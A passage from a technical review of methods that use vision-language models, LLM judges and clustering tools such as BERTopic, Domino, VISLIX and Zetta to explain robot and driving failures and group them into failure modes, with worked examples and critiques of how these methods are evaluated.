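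On the real videos, the three measures pick three different winners. Cosmos-Reason1-7B has the highest cosine similarity, though the judge accepted only 13% of its explanations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose an expert wrote "The robot dropped the pot on the way to the sink", and consider two possible answers:

- "The robot dropped the cup on the way to the sink."
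- "The pot slipped from the gripper while being carried."

Only the second answer is correct, because the first names the wrong object. One common form of ROUGE-L doubles the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, then divides by the total number of words in both. The first answer shares 10 words with the expert's 11-word answer, so it scores $20/22 \approx 0.91$. The second shares only "the", "pot" and "the", so it scores $6/20 = 0.30$.

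Embeddings handle synonyms better, but two sentences about a robot, a pot and a sink can have similar embeddings even if they give different causes. Length and style can also affect the score. Gemini's cosine similarity rose from 0.600 on simulated videos to 0.628 on real ones, while its agreement with the experts fell by 19 percentage points. For causes, the judge is the most sensible of the three measures.

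Gupta and colleagues used o4-mini as the judge, although it was also one of the models under test. Since it rated Gemini's explanations far above its own, a bias towards its own explanations can't account for Gemini's lead. A bigger concern is that the judge may be too lenient. If the expert wrote that the robot gripped the pot too close to the rim, a lenient judge might accept "the robot lost its grip", which would be much less useful to an engineer. Fixed prompts and deterministic settings make the verdicts repeatable, but they don't prevent this leniency. Having people check a sample of the verdicts would show whether the judge is too lenient.

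RoboFail's failures are also partly staged. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the episodes with the real arm follow a script that sets the outcome in advance. This makes the expert's answer more trustworthy than usual, because someone planned what would go wrong. But a planned failure may be easier to recognise than an accidental one.

It also matters that the VLM was told the run had failed. When Navasardyan and colleagues showed the 30 real episodes to Gemini 3 Flash without revealing the outcome, it recognised only 12 of them as failures in the main comparison and 17 in a repeat with different settings. They also found that models tend to predict success when the evidence is ambiguous. Stating that the run failed prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help the model identify what happened. If the model can't detect the failure in the images, it may guess a plausible cause.

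### Models trained on robot failures

Researchers had been generating explanations like these for several years, though for one run at a time. REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song published in 2023 with the RoboFail videos, turned a robot's recording into a written summary and prompted a general-purpose language model to explain the failure, without training the model on failures. It then passed the explanation to a planner, which tried to correct the mistake.

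Researchers then trained models for this task, and their main obstacle was a shortage of failures to train on. AHA (2024), by Duan and colleagues, generated failures by disturbing successful runs in a simulator. RoboFAC (2025), by Lu and colleagues, also relied mostly on simulation but added a small set of real failures that people produced by remote control. FailSafe (2025) went further and trained a model to output corrective movements that the robot can execute directly, because a sentence such as "move the gripper left" is of little use to many robot policies.

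Gupta and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with two of these specialised models on RoboFail's real videos, using AHA's version of the LLM judge. Gemini scored 55%, AHA-13B 47% and RoboFAC-7B 13%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models handle unfamiliar robots and scenes better. The RoboFAC result supports this, but Gemini's lead over AHA is only two or three videos out of 30. Gemini is also probably far larger than either model, so the comparison can't show whether training on failures helps a model of a given size.

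Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, tested that more directly. They took successful runs, altered some to create failures, and built more than 36,000 examples, using about 31,000 for training. In simulation, they changed the robot's actions, for instance by stopping the gripper from closing. With real recordings, they usually kept the video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot picking up a spoon might be paired with the instruction to pick up a fork. A larger VLM, given the reason for each failure, wrote step-by-step reasoning to train the new model.

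Training raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.65 to 0.78 on RoboFail, averaged over faulty plans and faulty actions. This accuracy measures whether the model can distinguish success from failure, which it could do while giving the wrong reason. Pacaud and colleagues report indirect evidence about the reasons. In 120 attempts with a real arm, half of them with deliberate disturbances, the robot succeeded 43 times without Guardian. It succeeded 74 times when a version of Guardian without written reasoning checked its work, and 82 times when the full version also passed its reasoning to the planner. The increase from 74 to 82 suggests that the reasoning helped, but it is small enough to be chance.

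Navasardyan and colleagues later tested Guardian and four other specialised detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and all five did worse than the models they were built on. Guardian's balanced accuracy averaged 0.63, against 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 models tested. But on videos that came from Pacaud and colleagues' own method of altering instructions, Guardian scored 0.85 and beat every other model. Most likely, it learned to recognise the kind of failure its developers had manufactured, and much of this skill did not carry over to other failures. A strong general-purpose model therefore looks like the better starting point for a company that wants to explain a new robot's failures.

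### Results with newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are now old, and newer models probably do better. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 80 runs of a real robot arm, ten for each of eight tabletop tasks. People had labelled each run with the stage at which it failed and the underlying cause, and a diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched both labels. GPT-5.5 diagnosed 69 of the 80 runs (86%) correctly at the first attempt.

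That figure isn't directly comparable with the 57% on RoboFail. GPT-5.5 saw each run from two cameras and chose from a fixed list of stages and causes, which the team had adapted to each task. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an explanation. A company could write such lists for failures it already understands, but they wouldn't help engineers find causes that nobody has thought of.

A second attempt corrected five of the eleven mistakes, but human labels had shown which answers to retry, and the system would not have those labels in practice. Yu and colleagues instead rebuild the scene in simulation and reject a diagnosis if the policy succeeds there too often.

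In four of the six runs that GPT-5.5 never diagnosed correctly, the camera had shifted slightly, and in the other two the lighting had changed. Neither change appears as an event in the video, since the camera, for example, may be in the wrong place throughout. To notice such a change, a model would need to compare the failed run with an earlier successful one. Driving logs could pose the same problem if, for instance, a sensor was slightly misaligned for the whole journey. Adding a few frames from a similar successful run to the prompt seems like an easy thing to try.

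Performance also depends a lot on what the recording shows. Yu and colleagues tested several general-purpose models on a benchmark from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), made up of questions about what went wrong in real robot videos and why. The best model scored somewhat under 70% without any adaptation. FailBench tests whether a model can recognize a failure, which it probably has to do before it can explain one. Models did well when they could judge the outcome from how an object moved, but none exceeded 0.60 in balanced accuracy on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole.

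All these tests involve robot arms. Gupta and colleagues had no expert-written causes for the dashcam crashes or the office robot's collisions, so they did not measure how often those explanations were right. The RoboFail figures are a poor substitute, because a crash involves other road users, higher speeds and causes outside the camera's view. A company could estimate the accuracy for its own fleet by having engineers write causes for 100 randomly chosen clips. If the VLM's explanations matched theirs for 70 clips, the match rate across all its clips would probably be within about nine percentage points of 70%.

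## Grouping written explanations into failure modes

A VLM rarely uses the same words when it explains two clips with the same cause. It might write "the car was tailgating a van that braked" for one crash and "the vehicle left too little room behind the truck ahead" for another. Before counting these as one failure mode, a person or program has to recognise that they describe the same cause.

Gupta and colleagues give OpenAI's o4-mini the full list of explanations and have it propose groups. They repeat this several times with differently worded prompts. The model then merges the results into one taxonomy and assigns each explanation to a failure mode or marks it as an outlier.

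### Proposing the groups

The March 2026 version of the paper gives three aims for the grouping. Explanations in the same group should mean similar things, the groups should overlap as little as possible, and together they should cover every explanation.

The model chooses the number of groups itself as it writes its answer, and no formula determines how much weight each aim gets. The aims can conflict. For example, splitting rear-end collisions into those on dry roads and those in heavy rain makes each group more uniform, but the rain group then overlaps with any group for poor visibility. Merging the groups removes the overlap but makes the result vaguer.

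This choice depends mainly on the wording of the prompt. In the June 2025 version, the starting prompt for the dashcam crashes contains an instruction to include rare groups. The resulting taxonomy has a mode for "Other Rare / Long-Tail Cases", whose keywords include wrong-way driving, a misaligned camera and a forklift. These crashes have little in common except that they are rare, and no single repair would prevent them. A prompt for the five most common causes would probably not have produced such a mode.

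The same prompt includes an instruction to group the explanations by type of "visual semantic" failure. An instruction to group them by which part of the software was at fault would probably produce a different taxonomy.

### Reconciling several attempts

Gupta and colleagues have the language model reword the starting prompt, and they run each new prompt on the full list so that the result depends less on one wording. The June 2025 version used three prompts, which cast the model as an expert in collision analysis, an expert in classifying failures, and a "taxonomy engineer", respectively. The prompts also specified different output formats. In a further call, the model combines the candidate taxonomies, merging overlapping groups and choosing one name for each.

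An invented example with five crashes shows what this last call has to resolve:

| Explanation | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| The car followed a van too closely | Rear-end collisions | Following too closely |
| In heavy rain, the car reacted late to a stopped truck | Rear-end collisions | Poor visibility |
| An oncoming car turned left across the lane | Other drivers' manoeuvres | Failure to yield |
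| A taxi merged without leaving room | Other drivers' manoeuvres | Unsafe merging |
| A parked car's door opened into the lane | Sudden obstacles | Other |

The model might combine "Rear-end collisions" with "Following too closely", replace "Other drivers' manoeuvres" with B's two narrower groups, and keep "Sudden obstacles" from A and "Poor visibility" from B. The merged taxonomy has five modes, more than A had. Unlike B, it has a mode that properly fits the car door, but the crash in the rain now fits two modes.

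Agreement between the candidates is only weak evidence that the groups are right, because the same model produced every candidate from the same explanations. If the VLM wrongly blamed rain for 30 crashes, every candidate would probably contain a rain mode. The three rewordings also differ more in the role and output format they specify than in their instructions for grouping the failures. Using models from different developers, or shuffling the explanations between runs, would better show which groups are robust.

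Reconciliation also doesn't help with very long lists, because the model must process every explanation for each candidate. Gupta and colleagues say that a single pass over a large collection is impractical, and they leave hierarchical clustering, which would work in stages, to future work. Their office robot had only 228 failures.

A fleet operator with 100,000 failures could discover the modes from a random sample and then assign the remaining failures to them one at a time. This works much better for common modes than for rare ones. A sample of 500 would miss a mode that accounts for 1% of failures less than 1% of the time, but it would miss one that accounts for 0.1% about 61% of the time.

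### Assignment and outliers

The language model assigns each explanation to a mode based on the modes' names, descriptions and keywords. The June 2025 prompt lets the model choose more than one mode, so the crash in the rain could count as both a rear-end collision and a visibility failure.

Research on cloud computing supports this choice. Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, at UCLA and Microsoft, analysed more than 2,000 incidents and found that a single root cause could not capture all the factors that contributed to an incident. They also criticised the common practice of making up categories while labelling incidents, because such categories miss many kinds of cause.

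Allowing a clip to belong to several modes changes the modes' frequencies, which can then add up to more than 100%. In the June 2025 version, Gupta and colleagues compared the model's early frequency estimates with the counts after assignment and found that most were close. But when each crash could belong to only one mode, the visibility mode had fewer crashes than estimated. The gap disappeared when crashes could belong to several modes. The office robot's collisions in narrow gaps and with low clutter followed the same pattern.

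This suggests that assigning each failure to only one mode hides conditions that contribute to the failure but aren't its most obvious feature. An engineer deciding whether to collect more night-time driving data could underestimate how many crashes involved darkness, because most of them would be counted only by type of collision.

Outliers may be rare or ambiguous failures, or the first examples of a new problem, so Gupta and colleagues suggest using them to refine the taxonomy later. But the assignment prompt allows the label "Other" only when no existing mode reasonably fits, which could hide new problems. Suppose a software update makes cars brake late behind trams. The model could assign those crashes to the existing mode for rear-end collisions, and the new problem would appear only as a small increase in that mode. Rerunning the discovery step on recent failures alone would make the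 new problem more likely to stand out.

### BERTopic and the problem of shared objects

Software could sort large collections of text before language models could do it from a prompt. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a widely applicable method that groups texts and names the groups in separate steps.

BERTopic first turns each text into an embedding. These embeddings have so many dimensions that the texts nearest to and farthest from a given text can be almost equally distant from it, which makes grouping difficult. The UMAP algorithm therefore compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions while trying to keep similar texts together. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, then makes each dense region a group and treats isolated texts as outliers. The number of groups depends on the data and the settings, but the user can have BERTopic merge the smallest groups until a chosen number remains.

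To name a group, BERTopic looks for words that are more typical of it than of the others. It gives word $t$ in group $c$ the weight

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the group, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is the number of times it occurs in all groups together, and $A$ is the average number of words per group. The logarithm lowers the weight of words that are common everywhere.

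Gupta and colleagues ran BERTopic on their explanations of RoboFail's kitchen failures. In a second variant, BERTopic-LLM, a language model also wrote a summary of each group. The four groups contained 100 explanations in total:

| Size | BERTopic's keywords | Name from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | the, water, to, mug, pot, it, robot, of, sink, with | Robot planning failures |
| 38 | the, to, it, robot, egg, bowl, plan, pan, potato, is | Robot task failures |
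| 12 | the, bread, slice, toaster, to, robot, failed, of, was, loaf | Robot action errors |
| 9 | the, remote, to, laptop, plan, on, it, television, navigate | Flawed robot plans |

Apart from filler words, the keywords mostly name objects. The groups seem to reflect what the robot was handling much more than what went wrong.

Liu and colleagues created ten simulated failures for each of RoboFail's ten tasks. The bread group and the television group are each about the size of one task, and the two large groups are each about the size of four, so BERTopic probably came close to recovering the list of tasks. Because every task has the same number of failures by design, an engineer could learn almost nothing about the robot's weaknesses from the sizes of these groups.

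To see how this happens, consider three possible explanations:

- "The robot dropped the mug on its way to the sink."
- "The robot never filled the mug at the sink."
- "The robot dropped the egg on its way to the pan."

An engineer working on the gripper would group the two drops together. But the two sentences about the mug and the sink may well have closer embeddings, because they share objects and a setting. BERTopic has no instruction to ignore the objects, while a language model can follow a prompt to group by cause.

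The filler words are a separate problem, because they can outrank informative words. Suppose each of four groups contains 1,000 words, "the" occurs 80 times in every group, and "mug" occurs 20 times in only one group. With natural logarithms, "mug" gets a weight of $20 \ln(51) \approx 79$ in its group, while "the" gets $80 \ln(4.125) \approx 113$. Grootendorst removed filler words from two of the three main datasets he tested. Removing them at the naming stage here would have produced cleaner keywords without changing the groups.

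Those three datasets were also much bigger, with 2,225 to 44,253 texts each. A method that looks for dense regions may struggle with 100 explanations, because a kind of failure with only a few examples may not form a dense region. BERTopic could do better on a large fleet's failures, where sorting the whole list with a language model becomes difficult. Before computing the embeddings, it would also be worth having the VLM write each cause without naming specific objects, as in "dropped an item while carrying it".

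### Scoring a taxonomy against experts

RoboFail comes with eight failure modes defined by experts, so a discovered taxonomy can be scored against them. Gupta and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of every discovered mode to every expert mode on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings form a matrix $S$ with a row for each of $L$ discovered modes and a column for each of $M$ expert modes.

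Cluster precision measures how well each discovered mode matches its closest expert mode. It is the mean of the highest values in the rows:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \max_j S_{ij}$$

Taxonomy coverage measures how well the discovered modes account for each expert mode. It is the mean of the highest values in the columns:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i S_{ij}$$

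The semantic alignment score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{CP} \cdot \mathrm{TC}}{\mathrm{CP} + \mathrm{TC}}$$

Here is an invented example with three modes on each side:

| Discovered mode | Expert: dropped object | Expert: missing step | Expert: misidentified object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost grip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Incomplete plan | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
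| Gripper trouble | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so cluster precision is 0.80. The highest values in the columns are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so coverage is about 0.63. Their harmonic mean is about 0.71. Coverage is low because no discovered mode resembles the experts' mode for misidentified objects.

The example also shows that the scores can give credit for redundant modes. "Gripper trouble" contributes 0.7 to precision even though it largely duplicates "Lost grip". Very broad modes can also score well. If the taxonomy had a single mode called "robot failure" and the language model rated its similarity to each expert mode at 0.6, all three scores would be 0.60, even though the taxonomy would not distinguish one kind of failure from another.

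### How the methods compare

On RoboFail, Gupta and colleagues report these scores in the March 2026 version:

| Method | Cluster precision | Taxonomy coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reconciliation | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Language model, average of four single runs | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| BERTopic-LLM | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |

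A single run of the language model scores below BERTopic-LLM, the stronger baseline, so the reported advantage over that baseline depends on reconciling several runs. Gupta and colleagues did not do the same for BERTopic, though they could have run it several times with different settings or embedding models and had a language model reconcile the results. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the lead comes from grouping with a language model and how much from combining several attempts.

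Combining attempts should improve coverage almost automatically, because an extra mode can never lower the highest value in a column. Precision could have fallen, but it also rose, from 0.818 to 0.920, so reconciliation seems to have improved the modes as well as adding to them. However, the paper reports only one result for the reconciled taxonomy and doesn't measure how much the score would vary if the team repeated the process.

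The score depends heavily on the quality of the group descriptions. The two BERTopic variants have the same groups with the same members, and only the text describing them differs. Better descriptions raised the harmonic mean by 0.179, more than twice the 0.083 by which the reconciled taxonomy leads BERTopic-LLM.

A high score also doesn't mean that the groups are useful. BERTopic-LLM scored 0.875 with four groups that Gupta and colleagues describe as broad and overlapping. They note that its general planning groups combine missing steps, steps in the wrong order and incorrect actions, which an engineer might fix in different ways.

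The same model, o4-mini, built the taxonomy and scored it, so it may give higher ratings to descriptions written in its own style. Scoring the taxonomy with another developer's model would show whether this affects the ratings.

None of the three scores measures how accurately clips are assigned to modes, so Gupta and colleagues tested this separately. The language model achieved a weighted F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for a simpler method that assigned each explanation to the mode with the most similar embedding.

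This large gap makes sense because matching an explanation to a failure mode requires some reasoning about what the mistake was. For example, an explanation might be that the robot put the pot on one burner and switched on another. The discovered mode "Planning Parameter & Resource Selection Errors" shares no words with that explanation and is far more abstract.

A weighted F1 score gives more weight to large modes. If a mode contains 3 of 100 explanations and the method gets all three wrong, that mode's own score lowers the total by at most about three percentage points. The method could therefore score 85.5% and still do poorly on rare failures. The paper also doesn't explain how the team matched the experts' labels to the discovered modes for this test.

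Gupta and colleagues scored a taxonomy on only one of the three datasets, RoboFail. It has only eight expert modes, so missing one entirely would lower coverage by 0.125. RoboFail's staged failures may also fall into clearer categories than accidental ones would.

The frequencies can be wrong even if the categories match the experts' perfectly. A taxonomy can contain every expert mode if the VLM explains a few examples of each correctly, even when its mistakes on other clips put them in the wrong mode. Engineers who use the frequencies to decide what to repair first would need to check them separately.

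### Why there is no single correct taxonomy

Gupta and colleagues concede that no single taxonomy is canonical, and human experts also categorize failures differently. RoboFail has eight failure modes, whereas the dataset behind *RoboFAC* has six types arranged on three levels. Similarly, Grootendorst says that two users may disagree about whether a topic found in text is coherent.

Different groupings can both be useful because people use them for different decisions. Suppose a kitchen robot has four recorded failures:

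| Failure | Group by cause | Group by object |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a glass bowl | Lost grip | Glass |
| Dropped a metal pot | Lost grip | Metal |
| Put a glass jug on a hot stove | Wrong plan | Glass |
| Heated an empty metal pot | Wrong plan | Metal |

How failures should be grouped depends on who will use the groups. An engineer who maintains the gripper needs them grouped by cause, but someone deciding whether the robot may handle glass in a customer's home needs them grouped by object. In driving, a team working on braking may want all rear-end collisions together, while a team planning where to collect data may want all crashes in the rain together.

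A company can keep both taxonomies, since assigning the same explanations a second time takes fairly little work. BERTopic's grouping by object wasn't very useful for RoboFail, but it might help a company whose robots fail far more often with mugs than with any other object.

Some taxonomies are still better than others for a given purpose. If the purpose is to choose repairs, engineers could take random pairs of clips from the same mode and judge whether one repair would plausibly prevent both failures. They could also run the whole process twice and count how many pairs grouped together in the first run are grouped together again in the second. If many pairs are split up, the mode frequencies are an unreliable guide to what to repair first.

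## Grouping failures by images, scenes and robot states

Some methods group failures directly by the images, the layout of the scene or the robot's measured movements. Because they don't first have a VLM write a cause for each failure, a wrong explanation can't put a failure in the wrong group. But they need other information, such as correct answers or recordings of successful runs, which a company may not have.

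### Slices of image data

The idea of grouping a model's mistakes automatically was first worked out for image classifiers. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a feature and on which a model does worse than average. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some of these models rely on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, so they often make mistakes on patients without one. Formally, a slice $S$ counts as weak if

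$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 0] - \epsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures performance, $S=1$ means that an image belongs to the slice, and $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin. With accuracy as the measure and a margin of 10 percentage points, a classifier that is right on 92% of patients with a drain and 78% of those without one has a weak slice.

The Domino algorithm takes in a trained classifier and images with their correct labels. It embeds each image with a model, such as CLIP, that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups, to the embeddings, the classifier's predictions and the correct labels together. Images tend to share a group if they look alike and the classifier made the same kind of mistake on them. Domino can also find words that describe each group, because text and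 images share a space.

PlaneSpot, a later algorithm by Plumb and colleagues, is simpler. It compresses the classifier's own image embeddings to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to the result.

Eyuboglu's team built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Domino identified the slices in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The test was fairly lenient because it checked only the ten highest-ranked examples in a group and didn't penalise extra groups that matched no known slice. An engineer would have to inspect those extra groups too, without knowing which groups were real. A later user study of Domino and PlaneSpot examined how well people do this.

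### Missed and false detections

A car's perception software has to locate objects as well as classify them, and one street scene may contain ten correct detections and one mistake. An embedding of the whole image can't separate the mistake from the correct detections, so *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds each detection separately.

They score a detection by dividing the area its box shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A score above 0.5 counts as correct. If a box is the right size but half a width too far to the left, it shares half its area with the correct box, and together they cover one and a half times the area of one box. The score is then 0.33, so the detection counts as a mistake.

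For every missed or false detection, VISLIX crops the object and a surrounding region twice the size, then joins the embeddings of the two crops. When one car detector mistook three barrels for a car, the wider crop gave useful context by showing that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX then groups the mistakes with UMAP and HDBSCAN, which BERTopic also uses on text. For one car detector, the groups included mistakes at an airport and mistakes involving motorcycles.

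Next, VISLIX adds correct detections that lie close to each group, which makes it possible to estimate how often the detector fails there. For example, a group might contain 30 missed cars at an airport. If VISLIX adds 10 correctly detected cars, the detector found only 25% of the cars in that setting, but if it adds 270, the detector found 90%.

Yan and colleagues use language models only after grouping the mistakes. A VLM answers questions about each mistake, a language model generates follow-up questions for up to ten rounds, and the answers are condensed into a summary of the group. Wrong answers could make the summary misleading, but they wouldn't change which mistakes are in the group.

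### Searching through predefined conditions

Engineers can also choose the conditions first and then search for combinations in which the model does badly. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from a list of features such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. Safety experts can take such a list from the system's operational design domain, which describes the conditions the system is supposed to work in.

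CLIP labels each pedestrian with these features, and a search algorithm called SliceLine ranks combinations of features by their error rate and the number of pedestrians who share them. The output might be "dark clothing and more than 90% hidden", which engineers can use to decide what kind of training images to collect.

CLIP's labels are sometimes wrong, and its performance drops from portraits of celebrities to pedestrians in street scenes. Such mistakes blur the difference between groups, so the team corrects for them:

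$$p(e \mid S) = \frac{p(e \mid C)\,p_{\neg C} + p(e \mid \neg C)\,(p_C - 1)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

Here $e$ means that the detector made a mistake, $S$ that the pedestrian has the feature, and $C$ that CLIP assigned it. $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ are the shares of CLIP's positive and negative labels that are correct.

Suppose a detector misses 26% of the pedestrians that CLIP labels as wearing dark clothes and 12% of the others. If CLIP's positive labels are right 80% of the time and its negative labels 90%, the corrected rate for dark clothes is

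$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.9 + 0.12 \times (0.8 - 1)}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.30$$

The correction assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's, but the team's own experiments show that this is not always true. For example, a distant pedestrian in poor light is hard for both models. The full formula has extra terms to account for related mistakes, but the practical version leaves them out because estimating them takes a lot of human effort.

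This method gives clearer groups than clustering, but it finds only what somebody has listed. A safety expert would probably not think to list "barrels in a sidecar" in advance.

### The correct answers still have to come from somewhere

Domino, PlaneSpot, VISLIX and the weakness detector work without anyone labeling the kinds of failure, but they need the correct answer for every image to identify the model's errors. For a pedestrian detector, the correct answers are usually boxes that people have drawn around every pedestrian in the test images, and a fleet's raw logs don't contain them.

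A company could treat the output of a larger offline model as correct, but the groups of failures would then include some of that model's mistakes.

### Recurring layouts in failed plans

In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) group failures by the arrangement of objects around the car. They used ROADWork, a dataset of drives through roadworks, to test six models that plan a car's path. They counted a plan as a failure if its points averaged more than 50 pixels from the reference path and its endpoint was more than 100 pixels away. Each model failed in roughly 70% to 82% of the scenarios.

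Distance in pixels is a crude measure because 50 pixels near the car cover much less road than 50 pixels near the horizon. A plan can also differ from the reference path and still be safe.

The team then took the scenes in which all the models failed and turned each image into a scene graph, a network of objects and the relations between them. A detector trained on roadworks finds objects such as cones and barriers. Software then records each object's direction from the car (ahead, left or right), its lane, and which of five distance bands it falls into. For example, a cone might be "in front", "in the middle lane" and "very near" (7 to 10 metres away).

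The method extracts from each graph the part containing the car and the roadworks objects around it. It discards parts with fewer than three nodes, merges those that contain the same structure, and keeps the smallest version as the representative. The published formula, taken literally, also drops the lanes at this stage, leaving a list of nearby objects with their directions and distances.

A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, then groups the representatives by their structure and by CLIP embeddings of the objects. The team chose ten groups because adding more reduced the spread within groups only slightly. The groups had no names, so people inspected them, combined similar ones and described the eight patterns that remained.

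These patterns describe the scene around the car, and the graph omits the path the model planned. A model that steers into a cone would therefore produce the same graph as one that stops needlessly in front of it. The method also mines only failed scenes, so it can't show which layouts are more common in failures than in successful plans.

Some indirect evidence suggests that similar scenes need similar repairs. Liao and colleagues had a VLM write code to correct the paths in past failures, and reused that code when a new scene resembled an old one. The resulting paths were, on average, about a third as far from the reference path as those of the ordinary VLM planners. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the eight patterns contributed.

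### The first departure from successful runs

When a robot attempts the same task many times, its failures can be compared with its successful runs. *Zetta ζ* (Ding, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups a simulated robot arm's failures by the moment they first depart from successful runs, then writes repairs without retraining the policy.

Zetta divides each task into milestones, such as grasping a bottle and lifting it, and stores the states that successful runs passed through at each one. A state can include the position of the arm, the position of the object and the forces between them. The earliest observable divergence is

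$$t_{\mathrm{EOD}} = \min\{\,t \mid \mathrm{dist}(s_t, s_t^{\mathrm{ref}}) > \epsilon,\ s_t^{\mathrm{ref}} \in I_{\mathrm{succ}}(\mu_t)\,\}$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, $\mu_t$ is its current milestone, $I_{\mathrm{succ}}(\mu_t)$ is the set of states from successful runs at that milestone, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The formula doesn't specify which reference state to use, but the closest one is the natural choice.

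In this invented example, a robot grasps a bottle and loses it on the way to a bowl. The state is just the distance between gripper and bottle in centimetres:

| Step | Milestone | Failed run | Closest successful state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaching | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | Approaching | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Grasped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Grasped | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Grasped | 5 | 1 | 4 |
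| 6 | Grasped | 12 | 1 | 11 |

With a threshold of 3 cm, the run departs from the successful ones at step 5, but with a threshold of 1 cm it departs at step 4, when the bottle begins to slip. Another robot might close its gripper beside the bottle and never pick it up. Both runs could end with the bottle on the table, but the second would depart before the grasp if the state also included how far the gripper is open.

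As written, the formula can miss a robot that stalls. A robot that stops halfway to the bottle is still in a position that successful runs passed through, so the difference may never exceed the threshold. Zetta also records the first milestone that a run failed to reach, which would catch this case.

The system groups failures by the moment of departure, the first missing milestone, the positions of the robot and object, and the tool in use. It then picks the run closest to the centre of each group and has an AI agent diagnose it in detail. The agent first checks whether the success criteria were wrong, which is sensible because many of RoboLab-120's recorded failures came from faults in the benchmark. After the diagnosis, it checks whether the same explanation fits the other runs in the group.

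A group of failures can be valid even if the first diagnosis is wrong. In a task where the robot had to put a wine bottle in a bowl, the agent first improved how the gripper approached the bottle, but the success rate rose only from 10% to 15%. When the agent instead made the robot check that it was still holding the bottle, the success rate rose to 95%.

Repairs can also expose hidden failures. On a task with a plate and a stove, the robot at first couldn't secure a grasp. After a repair fixed that, it began to lose the plate while carrying it. Engineers who group failures by the first departure should therefore regroup them after each repair.

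Ding and colleagues describe a test in which one combined repair must fix every failure in a group. This is close to what an engineer wants from a failure mode. But in their experiments on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks, they required success on only half of the targeted failures before moving on.

The whole system raised average success on LIBERO-Pro from 32% to 71%. (The 90.8% in the paper's abstract matches only two of the four task groups tested.) This gain reflects grouping, diagnosis and repair together, so it doesn't measure how good the failure groups are.

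### Grouping by geometry and naming afterwards

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) uses groups of failures to decide which demonstration to request from an expert next. It needs no successful runs for comparison. It uses the policy's loss, a number that is high when the policy is unsure of its action or fits that action poorly, and marks the first step where the loss rises above a threshold and stays there for several steps. With a threshold of 0.3, a three-step requirement, and losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it marks the fourth step and ignores the brief spike at the second.

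For most of its tasks, DISEIL describes that moment with six numbers. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, they are

$$\phi = [p_x,\ p_y,\ \sin\psi,\ \cos\psi,\ \rho,\ \delta]$$

The first two values give the block's position, $\psi$ is its angle, $\rho$ is the fraction of the run completed, and $\delta$ is the distance between the arm and the block. Using the sine and cosine of $\psi$ makes angles of 1° and 359° count as nearly the same.

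An algorithm then puts all the measurements on the same scale and repeatedly merges the most similar failures. It tries two to six groups and keeps the number that separates the failures best. With position alone, it can't distinguish a block at the wrong angle from one that is at the correct angle but has lost contact with the arm. Adding the angle improved the separation more than adding any other measurement.

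The groups get names only after they are formed. A VLM describes images from each failure, and a language model assigns the failure one of six causes, such as "grasp failure" or "contact instability". Each group is named after its most common cause.

Treating a group as one kind of failure can hide differences between its members. In one log from a task of wiping dirt off a surface, the system cited three members of a group. Two had the label "contact instability", but the third had "pose mismatch", and the language model also placed it in a different phase of the task. The system treated the group as contact instability and requested a demonstration based on one of the first two. It is unclear from the log whether the third failure belongs in another group or its label is wrong.

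Across three test settings, an average of 84% to 91% of the failures in each group shared the group's most common label. The labels came from the system's own language model, so these percentages measure how well two automatic methods agree, not how often either is right. They also depend on how common each label is. If 80% of all failures had the same label, random groups would score about 80%.

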